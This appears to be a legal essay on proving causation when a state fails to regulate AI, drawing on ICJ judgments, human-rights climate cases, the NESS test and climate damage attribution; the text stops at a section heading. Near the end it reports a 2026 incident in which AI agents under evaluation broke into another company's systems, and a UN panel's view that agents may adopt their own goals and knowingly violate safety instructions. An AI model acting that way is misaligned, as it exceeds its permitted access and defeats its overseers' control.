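Ugandan troops fought in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998 to 2003 and occupied Ituri, a district in the north-east. In 2005 the International Court of Justice found Uganda responsible for its soldiers' crimes. It also held that Uganda, as the occupying power, had failed in its duty of vigilance, which covered violence by rebel groups acting on their own. The two governments could not agree on reparation, so the Court decided it in *Armed Activities* (2022).

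Uganda argued that the Congo had to meet the 2007 standard, which required showing with sufficient certainty that the rebels would not have done the damage if Uganda had performed its duties as occupier. Uganda added that the conflict between the Hema and Lendu communities in Ituri had begun more than a century before its intervention. Under that standard, this might have been a strong defence, since even a vigilant occupier might well have failed to stop such a conflict.

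The Court instead placed the burden on Uganda to establish that a particular injury in Ituri was not caused by its failure to meet its obligations (paragraph 78). Without such evidence, the Court could conclude that Uganda owed reparation. The Court distinguished the Srebrenica case because Serbia had not been an occupying power.

The Court derived this burden from the nature of Uganda's obligation, as the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ’s Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* points out. The judgment explains little further, but there are two plausible reasons. An occupier controls the place where the harm happens, so its vigilance is likely to affect whether harm occurs. An occupier is also better placed to preserve evidence, and the Congo had complained that Uganda caused the situation in which evidence disappeared.

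Outside Ituri, the Court applied the ordinary rules. It refused reparation for damage caused by rebel groups there, because it had found in 2005 that Uganda did not control them and had not breached its duty of vigilance over their illegal activities. It made a partial exception for one movement that Uganda had unlawfully supported, and asked in each instance whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of the injury. Claims over the same kind of violence in the same war could therefore have opposite results depending on whether it happened inside or outside Ituri.

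A state claiming for AI harm would like the Ituri rule to apply but will struggle to get it, because the respondent controls the territory where the developer works, while the harm happens in the claimant's own territory. The International Court of Justice expressly held in *Corfu Channel* that a state's control over its own territory does not shift the burden of proof, and it refused to presume causation in its 2025 climate opinion. The claimant's best argument is the narrower one that the Court applies the burden of proof flexibly when the respondent is better placed to establish certain facts, as the Court repeated in 2022. A government may well hold the only copies of a developer's safety reports. But the Court also repeated that it will not presume that missing evidence would have helped one side, so if the respondent never ordered any tests, the claimant cannot ask the judges to assume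 that the results would have been alarming.

### A real prospect of a different outcome

The European Court of Human Rights uses a more lenient test. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an association of older Swiss women and four individuals challenged Switzerland's climate policy, with the women complaining that heatwaves endangered their health. In April 2024 the court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had breached the right to respect for private and family life, according to its *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024).

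Switzerland had argued, in a passage Nollkaemper quotes, that its omissions could not "cause, on their own, the suffering claimed by the applicants". This but-for argument was hard to fault on the facts, because Swiss emissions are too small to produce or prevent a heatwave. The judges answered that each state has its own share of responsibility and cannot escape it by pointing to others. They asked whether reasonable measures the authorities had failed to take would have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, so the applicants did not have to show that the measures would certainly have worked.

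This standard resembles the one in paragraph 430 of the Srebrenica judgment, where it was enough that the neglected measures "might have contributed". Courts use both tests to decide whether a state has broken its obligation, not what it must pay, so a claimant that cites *KlimaSeniorinnen* on compensation is extending it beyond that use. Nollkaemper, writing before the 2025 climate opinion, likewise found that judges in the climate cases had relaxed causation when deciding responsibility but had not yet worked out how to allocate compensation.

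The European Court of Human Rights accepted that heatwaves had affected the quality of life of some of the four women who applied individually, but held that none of them qualified as a victim under the European Convention. The threshold was high, and the judges were not persuaded that the women needed individual protection beyond what ordinary adaptation to the heat could provide. Of the complaints about climate measures, only the association's succeeded. A government suing over an AI system would not have to meet this victim requirement, but it also could not simply adopt the court's test, which the judges developed for a state's duties under a human rights treaty.

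### What would lawful regulation have changed?

Whichever test applies to compensation, the court has to decide what to compare the actual events with. In 2007 the ICJ asked what would have happened if Serbia "had acted in compliance with its legal obligations". International law does not forbid states from letting companies build powerful AI models, so a court should imagine the same industry and the same criminals, but with a government that used due diligence, rather than a world without AI.

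Suppose the yearly risk that criminals would shut down a hospital was 1 per cent before such models existed and is now 10 per cent. The models account for nine percentage points of that risk. If careful regulation would have kept the risk at 4 per cent, the respondent's failure to regulate carefully accounts for six of those points. The other three come from activity that the respondent could lawfully permit.

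The parties will disagree about what careful regulation means. Due diligence rarely requires one particular measure, and the European Court of Human Rights said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that it was not its task to determine exactly what a state should have done. This matters little when the only issue is breach, but a court that awards compensation needs a more definite measure, because it cannot estimate the effect of an unspecified one.

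The claimant will argue that independent testing, with a power to delay release, would have cut the risk to 4 per cent. The respondent will argue that the lightest lawful programme, perhaps a review of the developer's own results, would have cut it only to 7 per cent. In principle the respondent has the stronger argument, because a state owes no compensation for falling short of good practice that the law did not require. A claimant should therefore base its account of due diligence on a firm benchmark, such as what comparable governments were already doing when the developer released the model.

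### From a change in risk to a share of the harm

Imagine 100 comparable hospitals. In one year criminals using newly released models shut down 10 of them, and due diligence by the respondent would have reduced the number to 4. Of the 10 hospitals actually hit, 6 would have escaped. If nothing distinguishes the claimant's hospital from the other 9, the probability that the failure made the difference is

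(10 − 4) / 10 = 60 per cent.

If due diligence would have cut the risk only from 10 per cent to 7 per cent, the result is (10 − 7) / 10, or 30 per cent. The general formula is the actual risk minus the risk with due diligence, divided by the actual risk. Epidemiologists make the same calculation when a worker exposed to a chemical develops a disease that also occurs without exposure.

The formula assumes that due diligence would have spared some hospitals without endangering others, so that the 4 that would still have been hit are all among the 10 actually hit. This may be false, because if testing had kept one model off the market, criminals might have turned to a second model that worked better against a different type of hospital. If 2 of the 4 would then have been hospitals that in reality escaped, diligence would have spared 8 of the actual 10, and the true figure would be 80 per cent.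 When the assumption fails, the formula gives too low a number, so a claimant can safely rely on it as a minimum.

Other mistakes can make the number too high. The 10 and the 4 must describe groups of hospitals that differ only in how diligent the respondent was. If the 4 comes from a country that supervises testing but also has better-defended hospitals, the defences explain part of the gap. The claimant's hospital must also be typical. If investigators find that the criminals got in with a stolen password and used the model only to write the ransom note, the average for 100 hospitals is almost irrelevant.

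Even if a reliable estimate gives a 60 per cent chance that the state could have prevented the attack, a court must still decide whether that is enough to prove causation. Domestic courts that decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities would usually award the claimant the whole loss if the figure is above 50 per cent and nothing if it is below. The ICJ has never put a number on its "sufficient degree of certainty", but after its Srebrenica ruling it seems unlikely to find causation proved when there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack would have succeeded anyway.

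Peréz-León-Acevedo recounts in *Causation in Climate Change* that English judges have been wary of statistics like these. In asbestos cases, they let a worker recover damages from an employer that had materially increased the risk of disease, because nobody could tell whose fibre had caused it. But they have confined this rule to asbestos. In *Sienkiewicz*, Lord Phillips limited it to cases where conventional proof is impossible, and warned that epidemiological evidence usually needs support from other evidence. Peréz-León-Acevedo thinks English law could inform the ICJ, which named no test for factual causation in the climate opinion.

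A court could also award a share of the loss, so that the respondent pays 60 per cent in one case and 30 in the other. This seems fairer than a sharp cut-off, but the ICJ has given it little support. In *Armed Activities* the Congo claimed 45 per cent of all the damage from the conflict on its territory, which was supposedly the share of the country under Ugandan influence. The Court said that this had "no basis in law or in fact". The objection has less force against a percentage derived from measured risks, since a share of territory does not show who caused which damage.

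Causation is easier to prove when a state claims on behalf of many victims. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the respondent's failure made a difference to each of 10 hospitals, and the cases are independent, the chance that it made no difference to any of them is about 1 in 10,000. At 30 per cent, it is about 3 in 100. The claimant can therefore be nearly certain that at least one hospital would have escaped harm, even if it cannot identify which. In its 2022 judgment, the Court held that a claimant need not tie each loss to a named victim in cases of mass injury. It also held that it may exceptionally award a global sum when the evidence leaves no doubt that the wrongful act caused a substantiated injury but does not show its precise extent. That case concerned a war with very many victims, however, and a respondent will argue that ten hospitals are different.

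### A claim against a state that left AI testing unsupervised

In the hospital example, a criminal used an AI model to shut down a hospital, and the respondent had not supervised the developer's safety tests. Each link between supervision and a failed attack is uncertain. Suppose proper testing had a 90 per cent chance of revealing that the model could break into networks. If it had, there was an 80 per cent chance that the regulator or the developer would have restricted the model, and if they had restricted it, an 83 per cent chance that the criminal would have failed. Multiplied together, these come to about 60 per cent, which matches the fall in risk from 10 to 4. If each chance were 70 per cent, the product would be only about 34 per cent, so a claimant could show that each step was more likely than not and still lose because the whole chain was not.

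The judgments would treat the 60 per cent case very differently.

| Test | What must be shown about the untested model | Likely result at 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* | Officials knew of the danger in time to warn the hospital, and did not | Compensation if a warning would have protected the hospital; the effect of testing is beside the point |
| *Bosnia v. Serbia*, paragraph 430 | Officials knew or should have known of a serious danger, and manifestly failed to use means that might have helped | Breach |
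| *Bosnia v. Serbia*, paragraph 462 | Supervision would have averted the attack, with sufficient certainty | Probably a declaration and no compensation |
| *Armed Activities*, inside Ituri | The claimant shows breach and loss; the respondent must show that its failure did not cause the loss | Compensation |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* | Supervision had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm | Breach, with compensation left open |

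If supervision would have cut the risk only to 7 per cent, the claimant could still establish a breach under paragraph 430 or *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Ituri rule would help the claimant less, because the respondent could show that the attack would probably have succeeded anyway. The Court did not say how strong Uganda's evidence had to be, so it is unclear whether a 70 per cent chance would be enough to disprove causation.

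In an ordinary AI claim, the respondent will cite the test in paragraph 462, and the claimant should prepare for it. The claimant can improve its position by choosing which omission to complain about. If it complains that the respondent should have regulated AI better, it faces a long argument over what regulation would have achieved. A complaint that the respondent's officials learned on Monday that criminals were inside a hospital's network, and told nobody before the shutdown on Thursday, is much closer to *Corfu Channel*. The claimant must prove that the officials knew, which may be difficult, but the rest of the causal argument is short. This approach does not work against a government that took care not to find out, so there the claimant has to return to the failure to supervise.

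The claimant there has an advantage that Bosnia lacked, because a court's experts can run the missing safety tests on a stored copy of the model, much as the naval experts sailed a darkened ship past the Albanian look-outs. Nobody could repeat the days before Srebrenica with a more active government in Belgrade. The new tests would show only whether testing would have revealed the danger. The experts can run them only if the developer kept the exact version it released, and they would have to use methods available to a regulator at the time, since newer ones might find dangers that nobody could have detected then.

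## What if the harm would have happened anyway?

Suppose the new tests show that proper supervision would have kept the model off the market. The respondent can still argue that the criminal would have used another model, because a developer in another country had already released an equally capable one or was about to. On this replacement defence, the hospital would have lost its systems anyway, so the failure to supervise made no difference.

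An arms dealer can likewise argue that his customers would have bought elsewhere. *Overdetermined Atrocities* (Stewart, 2012) uses the dealer Viktor Bout as one of several examples and calls overdetermination a central moral problem of our time. Overdetermination means that more causes were present than the harm needed, so removing one would not have prevented it. The replacement defence depends on this meaning. *Causation in the law of state responsibility and the problem of overdetermination* (Plakokefalos, 2015) uses the word more broadly, for any harm with several causes, including natural events and the victim's own conduct.

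### Where the but-for test breaks down

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) illustrates the problem with the example of a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have been enough to burn the forest. Under the but-for test, neither counts as a cause of the fire, because the forest would still have burned if either one had been absent.

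In *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law*, Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020) imagine the United States and Iraq bombing the same hospital at the same moment, when either attack alone would have destroyed it. Each government could argue that the other's bombs would have destroyed the hospital anyway. Nollkaemper and colleagues conclude that the but-for test does not help in such a case, and that a court can instead ask whether each contribution was sufficient for the harm.

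Their next example is less convincing. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people towards Lampedusa ran out of fuel and drifted for 16 days. Only 11 survived. Several states, including Italy and Malta, had vessels nearby and received distress signals. Nollkaemper and his co-authors treat each state's failure to rescue as sufficient for the deaths. But if any one of them had sent a ship in time, the passengers would have lived, so each failure passes the but-for test.

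An AI attack can have the same structure as the boat case. Suppose the developer's government could have stopped the attack by blocking the model's release, and the cloud provider's government could have stopped it by cutting off the computing power. Each government's failure to act was necessary for the harm, so neither can deny causation by pointing to the other's failure. The but-for test fails only when there were more sources of danger than the attack needed, as when several states each allowed the release of a dangerous model.

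Climate defendants make a related argument, that their emissions are too small to matter. Nollkaemper shows that courts have split over it. An Australian tribunal rejected a challenge to a coal mine partly because the applicants had not shown that eliminating its emissions would have the slightest effect on global warming. In *Urgenda*, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a country is still responsible for its share even if cutting its own emissions would change very little. That case concerned a duty to cut emissions, however, and nobody sought compensation.

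### The NESS test

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré developed an alternative in 1959, which the American tort scholar Richard Wright refined in 1985 and named the NESS test. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. In Halpern's version, a court looks for a group of events, including the act, that all actually happened and were together enough to produce the harm. The act was a cause if the other events in the group would not have been enough without it.

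The act must be necessary to make that group of events sufficient for the harm, but the harm might have happened without the act. The arsonist's match passes this test because it was enough to start the fire on its own, even if the lightning would have started it too.

Suppose five states, A to E, each fail to supervise a developer, and each developer releases a dangerous model. Assume for simplicity that supervision would certainly have stopped each release. Criminals run all five models to shut down a hospital. They need two, because one has to check the other's work, but any two of the five would be enough.

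No state passes the but-for test. If A had stopped its developer, the criminals would still have had four models, and the same is true of B, C, D and E. But the releases by A and B together were enough for the attack, and B's alone would not have been enough, so A's release was a necessary element of a sufficient set. The same argument works for every other state, so all five caused the harm.

A court could try to keep the but-for test by asking what would have happened if all five states had done their duty. The attack would have failed. But the court would then need a rule for deciding which states belong in the group. Suppose a sixth state had licensed a harmless translation program that week. Removing all six releases would also have prevented the attack, even though the sixth contributed nothing to it. The NESS test excludes the sixth state because its program isn't a necessary part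 of any set of conditions sufficient for the attack.

### A score for each state

A plain yes or no treats a state that was decisive in the same way as one among many. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a degree of responsibility to separate them:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the act became decisive. Anything that was not a cause scores 0. In an election won 6–5, every winning vote was decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

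State A becomes decisive when exactly one other release remains, so three of the other four must be removed. That makes k equal to 3 and A's score 1/4. If only A and B had released models, each would already have been decisive and would score 1.

| Dangerous releases, when any two suffice | Does each state pass the but-for test? | Does each pass the NESS test? | k | Score of each state | Sum of the scores |
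|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 2 | 1/3 | about 1.33 |
| 5 | No | Yes | 3 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

A court cannot treat the scores as shares of the damages because, as the last column shows, the claimant would recover its loss twice if there were two releases. The scores also do not measure how careless each government was, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives open to each actor.

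Halpern calls the formula naive. He suggests that in some settings the score should fall faster, perhaps as 1/2ᵏ, which would give each of the five states 1/8. He also cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original formula predicts. Either formula is useful to a claimant because A's score shrinks as more states release models but never reaches zero, whereas under the but-for test A stops counting as a cause as soon as a third state releases one.

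### Models that were used and models in reserve

The result changes if the criminals had access to all five models but used only those from A and B. The other three would have worked if needed, but they played no part in the harm.

Philosophers call this pre-emption. In their standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Chockler and Halpern count only Suzy's throw as a cause, so Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1/2 rather than 1, because whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw only if Billy's is removed.

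By the same reasoning, C, D and E score 0. They may have broken their duty to prevent harm, but their breaches did not cause this loss. A and B remain causes, which weakens the replacement defence, since the rival model that a respondent points to is usually one the criminals never ran. The exact score for A and B depends on which facts the court holds fixed. If it has to imagine the three reserve models removed, A and B score 1/4 each. Halpern notes that Suzy would score 1 if the modeller may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. A claimant would likewise ask the court to hold fixed the fact that nobody ran the other three models.

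The NESS test handles such cases less well than the forest fire. Halpern takes an example from Wright in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause of it. Wright answers that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was still alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea guaranteed her death anyway, so adding this condition does not make the set of conditions any more sufficient. He also asks whether a court that adds it must then add that Pamela had no natural immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

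He concludes that the NESS test needs a proper definition of "sufficient", which requires writing down which facts are in play and how each affects the others. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) argues that equations describing these relations can express Wright's test correctly, although Wright distrusts such equations. In an AI case, the parties can avoid much of this dispute by specifying the mechanism. "State C allowed a dangerous release" is too general. The fact to prove is that someone used C's model to attack this hospital, which may be provable from server logs if the developer hosts the model, but probably not if the criminals ran their own copy.

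The respondent's defence is weaker if the rival model did not yet exist. If the model would have appeared six months later, the respondent's failure at least brought the attack forward by six months, and the hospital might have repaired its security in that time.

### Was the victim any worse off?

A respondent that fails to defeat causation by arguing that the harm would have happened anyway can make nearly the same argument against paying compensation. Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* separates the question of whether an act contributed to an injury from whether the person who committed it should pay if the victim would have been no better off without it.

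This second argument is strong in international law because the *Chorzów* formula bases reparation on what would have happened without the breach. If A had done its duty and everyone else had acted as they did, the criminals would have used C's model and the hospital would still have shut down, so on a literal reading of the formula A owes nothing.

The best reply depends on whether C also broke the law. If it did, A is relying on another state's breach as its defence. Accepting that defence would leave the claimant unable to recover from either state, because nobody used C's model. A court has good reason to refuse that outcome and to compare the actual events with a world in which both states did their duty. But if C supervised its developer with due diligence and the testers still missed the danger, the hospital would have suffered the same loss with no state to blame. A then has a much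 better case for paying little or nothing.

The existing rules on multiple causes do not fully settle this question. Columbia Law School's *Shared blame, shared bill* cites the International Law Commission's view that practice does not support reducing reparation merely because other causes contributed to the harm, except where the victim was also at fault. The ICJ's 2025 climate opinion reaches a similar conclusion. Both help a claimant when all five models were used in the attack. But a model held in reserve contributed nothing, so a respondent could argue that the rule does not cover its defence. At the least, a court should make the respondent prove that the replacement was available, that the criminals would have used it, and that it would have worked.

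### Marginal risk

AI developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the harm people could already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is a sensible way to decide where safeguards will do the most good, but it is a poor guide to who caused a harm because it depends on the order of events.

Suppose the five developers release their models one after another, from state A to state E. The attack is still impossible after the first release. The second makes it possible, and the last three add nothing. If responsibility depends on marginal risk, B is responsible for everything and the other four states for nothing, even though the criminals ran all five models. If the developers had released in the opposite order, D would be wholly responsible. And if all five release on the same day, each expecting the others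 to go ahead, each can calculate that its own release adds no risk.

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision, on the ground that the company would then add little to the risk. Companies revise these policies often, so a claimant would need the version in force when the developer released the model.

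Such a clause can make the rival's government responsible for more than its own developer's model. If state C lets its developer release a model recklessly, and a developer in state A weakens its safeguards in response, C's failure to stop the release has also helped cause the weaker safeguards. That link may even pass the but-for test, because A's developer would have announced that the release was its reason.

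The clause protects A's government less than it protects the developer. If a claimant can extend the climate opinion's reasoning about combined risks to AI, a marginal risk near zero would not excuse a regulator that never considered the combined risk. The public announcement would also give the claimant a dated record showing that the developer knew of the danger.

### Is everyone a cause?

Critics object that the NESS test counts far too many things as causes. The attack on the hospital also depended on electricity, chips, undersea cables, a university that taught the developer's engineers to program, and the hospital's decision to buy computers. Each belongs to some set of conditions sufficient for the shutdown.

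Defenders accept this and say that causation alone was never meant to determine who is responsible. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, separates natural causation from legal responsibility, and both from the final decision about who pays. The electricity company contributed to the attack in the way that oxygen contributes to a fire, but it did nothing wrong.

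Requiring a breach excludes most contributors to the harm. Under the *Guiding Principles* (Nollkaemper et al.), a contribution that breaks no international obligation gives rise to no shared responsibility. *Causation* (Wright and Puppe 2016) adds that the injury must result from the wrongful aspect of the defendant's conduct. Suppose a state lawfully approved a model but failed to make its developer report incidents, and the model was later used in an attack. The model's release helped cause the attack, but the state's only wrong was its failure to require reports, which may have had no effect on the attack.

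Other losses are too remote to claim, such as the pharmacy's lost customers. Nollkaemper and his co-authors would also excuse a state from reparation if its contribution was negligible. They mention a test under which a contribution must have played "more than a minimal role" in what produced the damage.

This reply works well against the electricity company but less well when many states have broken the same duty. If forty governments failed to require testing, asking whether a state breached its duty excludes none of them. Most would still be excluded because no model from their territory was involved in the attack. The remaining states may include some whose developers released fairly weak models, and the NESS test can give an uncertain answer for those states.

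Halpern shows why with another of Wright's examples. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another 13, when 14 are enough to cause injury. The first factory is clearly a cause. If it could only have discharged all 15 units or none, Halpern says, the second factory was not a cause, because its 13 units were either unnecessary or too few. But if the first could have discharged only 4 units, for example, the second factory's 13 would have been needed to cause the injury, so it counts as a cause too. An AI release resembles this second case, because developers can restrict a model's users or switch off some of its abilities. A state whose developer supplied the weaker of two models therefore cannot assume that it escapes responsibility because the other model was stronger.

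The NESS test defeats the argument that a wrongdoer stops being a cause when enough others also do wrong. Courts must still decide when a cause is too remote, and the ICJ's requirement of a "sufficiently direct and certain" nexus gives them little guidance.

### What international courts do

No international rule requires courts to use the NESS test or any other particular test of factual causation. Plakokefalos argues that confusion over causation has led international courts and tribunals to make unconvincing decisions, especially where causes overlap, and that clear tests would make their rulings easier to predict. Pusztai reviewed the case law in a Cambridge thesis also called *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility*. He found recurring solutions to recurring problems, but no substantial basis for claims that one specific test is a general principle of law.

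The ICJ asked a but-for question when it refused Bosnia compensation in 2007, but that case involved no second perpetrator ready to commit the same crime. The *Naulilaa* arbitration, decided in 1930, comes closer to the replacement defence. Portugal claimed for livestock and equipment it had lost, and extra costs it had incurred, by responding hastily to a German attack on one of its colonies. Germany argued that the damage would have occurred independently of its attack. The arbitrators held that the attack had made Portugal speed up and redirect its forces, and that the two together had caused the damage. Nollkaemper and his co-authors read this as an application of something like the NESS test, which Wright named half a century later.

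The same principles extend the idea to surplus polluters. If pollution from 15 states is enough to wipe out a marine species and five more states also pollute, those five still share responsibility, because their pollution could have been necessary if some of the first 15 had held back. The policy reason is that a wrongdoer should not escape responsibility because others have already contributed to the same injury. However, the principles were written by scholars and do not bind any court.

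The replacement defence would be weak under the foreseeability standard that Lanovoy favours in *Causation in the Law of State Responsibility* (2022). A government that says criminals could have obtained the same capability from several other countries comes close to admitting that it could have foreseen the attack.

Orakhelashvili's *Causation in International Law* (2022) criticises the use of overdetermination and the NESS test, which come from tort law and philosophy, and sets out to work from the international legal system instead of national concepts. A claimant before the ICJ could meet that criticism by not mentioning the NESS test. It could instead cite *Naulilaa* and the Court's own statement that other causes do not excuse a wrongdoer, and then prove from the records that the criminals used the respondent's model.

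## Can contributions to AI harm be measured as emissions are?

Server records can tie one model to one attack, but they are much less useful to a state that complains of thousands of small frauds, or of a danger that developers in several countries created together. States harmed by climate change face a similar difficulty, which scientists have greatly reduced by estimating how much damage each emitter has done. Similar estimates are probably not possible for AI.

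### How scientists put a number on one emitter

Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from Texas warms the planet as much as a tonne from Poland. Total warming is roughly the sum of what each emitter causes, and states already report their emissions to the UN. Once scientists know how much a state emitted and when, they can estimate its effect without knowing anything about its factories or motives.

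Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin attributed climate damages to individual countries' emissions in a 2022 study covering 174 countries, and Dartmouth's *National attribution of historical climate damages* makes the results public. They ran a simple climate model with all recorded emissions, then ran it again without one country's emissions from 1990 onwards. The difference between the two runs is the warming due to that country. They used larger climate models to convert this global figure into local temperatures, and past economic data to estimate the income gained or lost as a result.

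They found that the five largest emitters (the United States, China, Russia, Brazil and India) together caused about $6 trillion in lost income since 1990. The United States accounted for 16.5 per cent of the world's losses and China for 15.8 per cent. Most of the losses fell on hot, poor countries, while some cold ones gained. Only about a third of countries had an effect large enough to distinguish from statistical noise. Pakistan emitted an average of 35 million tonnes of carbon a year and was linked to $130 billion of losses, but Bolivia, with 32 million tonnes, could not be linked to any.

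In *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, the same researchers, Callahan and Mankin (2025), removed the emissions of fossil fuel producers from their calculations one at a time, including emissions from customers burning the fuel. This time they measured the temperature of the five hottest days of each year and estimated how much that heat had slowed economic growth. Chevron's emissions account for about 0.025°C of the warming by 2020 and for $1.98 trillion of losses between 1991 and 2020, with a 90 per cent range of $0.79 trillion to $3.57 trillion for the losses. Even the 99 per cent range excludes zero, so the evidence that Chevron's emissions did harm is much stronger than the evidence for the size of that harm.

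Their figures also show that the contributions roughly add up. The losses attributed to Saudi Aramco, Gazprom, Chevron, ExxonMobil and BP total $9.4 trillion when calculated separately and about $9 trillion when calculated together. Each extra percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds roughly $834 billion in losses.

This approach lets claims against small emitters meet the but-for test, because it estimates how much worse their emissions made the damage instead of whether the damage would have happened without them. It works less well for single events. Chevron's estimated share of the losses from Russia's 2010 heatwave is $2.8 billion, but the range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion.

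### Where the number is weak

The studies remove all of an emitter's emissions, but a claimant can adapt the method by removing only those that proper regulation would have prevented. If those made up 0.5 per cent of the world total, the respondent's breach would account for about $417 billion of losses worldwide, and the claimant could claim the part suffered in its own territory.

That figure is rough because it depends on when the counting starts, a legal question that climate modelling cannot settle. For an emitter responsible for 5 per cent of emissions, Callahan and Mankin put the losses at $4.2 trillion if a court counts from 1850 and $2.5 trillion if it counts from 1990. Counting from 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming, gives $3.3 trillion.

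The most serious scientific objection concerns the last step, estimating economic loss from temperature. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, used data on 203 countries and more than 700 climate predictors to test whether models built on part of the data could predict economic growth in the rest. Average temperature, which the 2022 study relied on, had no predictive power. Even the best predictor, a measure of the previous year's humidity, was weak.

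Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that the problem can't be fully solved, because the effect of climate on growth varies so much between places and over time. A few unusual years can also sway the estimates. The 2022 study took its economic model from a 2015 paper, and removing six of that paper's more than 6,000 observations weakens the estimated effect by about a quarter. As ProMarket points out, Curtin and Burgess dispute only whether economists can measure the economic harm from warming, though some readers concluded that warming does little.

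This criticism applies less to the 2025 study because it relies mainly on extreme heat, though it also infers losses from past economic growth. A cautious claimant would use the climate models to show how much hotter the respondent's emissions made the claimant's territory, then prove its losses with repair bills and hospital records instead of national income.

### Three kinds of AI harm

The ICJ asked whether damage was due to climate change, and then how far it was due to a particular state. The equivalent questions for AI are whether an AI system caused the harm, and how far a particular state's breach caused it. Which question the claimant fails on depends on the kind of harm.

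| Harm | What plays the part of the emission | Do contributions add up? | Where the claim fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single incident traced to one system | The release or operation of that system | No, they form a chain | How far the state's breach caused it |
| Many small harms, such as fraud | Each misuse of a model | The losses do, but the effects of removing each state's models do not | How much of the total AI caused |
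| A danger point that competing developers cross together | Each advance towards the dangerous capability | No, the harm arrives all at once | How far one state's breach caused it |

In a single incident in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both companies are American, so this was not a dispute between states, but the same thing could happen across a border. Establishing causation in such a case doesn't require a climate-style simulation, because investigators can follow the agents from one system to the other if the logs survive. The main difficulty is then showing what proper supervision would have changed.

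Experts already disagree about what caused the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, made it the subject of its first thematic brief. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the breach mainly as a failure of the model, when it was a failure of corporate oversight.

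A claimant would much prefer to blame the harm on inadequate isolation, because a government inspector can insist that a company isolate its tests from the internet. If the cause was a training flaw that nobody knows how to remove, the respondent can say that inspection would not have removed it. The claimant could still reply that a government that knew of such a flaw should have insisted on stronger isolation.

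For fraud and routine cyberattacks, even the total harm caused by AI is hard to estimate. If people in the claimant state lose $500 million a year to fraud, working out how much is due to AI requires an estimate of what they would have lost without it. Climate scientists can remove emissions from a physical model, but there is no comparable model of how criminals behave. Researchers could check whether fraud rose faster in countries whose languages AI models write well, but those countries may also have more people banking online, which could also increase fraud. Victims often cannot tell whether AI wrote the message that fooled them.

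Even with a good estimate, the states' contributions would not add up as emissions do. Say losses would have been $400 million without AI, and AI added $100 million. Criminals used models from state A for $60 million of that and models from state B for $40 million. Without A's models, the criminals would have moved most of their work to B's, and losses would have fallen by only $20 million. Without B's models, losses would have fallen by $10 million. These two reductions total $30 million, but removing both states' models would have prevented the full $100 million.

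Callahan and Mankin avoid this problem by holding the oil trade constant, so nobody replaces Chevron's oil in their simulations. A claimant could ask a court to ignore replacement models in the same way. The NESS test gives this approach some support, but the respondent will raise the replacement defence and point out that a criminal can switch to another model in a few minutes.

Harm that occurs only after AI crosses a capability threshold is the least like climate damage. If developers in three states are racing, and AI can disable national power grids only once it reaches a certain level of skill, then progress below that level disables no grids, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little heat. Developers also learn from each other, so two laboratories that make the same discovery do not advance AI twice as far as one would.

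If an attack followed, investigators could probably establish that AI carried it out, but dividing responsibility among states would be much harder. Without one state's developers, the attack would usually have come later rather than been smaller. The world might have reached the danger point eight months later without State A's developers, four months later without B's, and one month later without C's. Those months could matter a great deal if grid operators would have used them to repair their defences, but there is no obvious way to convert them into shares of the damage.

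Climate lawyers face a similar problem with tipping points, where a little more warming sets off a large and sudden change. In *Legal Theories of Liability for Climate Harm*, Viñuales asks whether all emitters should be held responsible for the last few tonnes of emissions, or only the large ones, or perhaps a single group. He considers the question wide open, but thinks the most likely solutions are strict liability, which does not depend on how careful the emitter was, or public law rules aimed at the risk that large emitters create. Neither gives a claimant a way to measure one state's share of the damage.

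### Computing power, usage and incident counts

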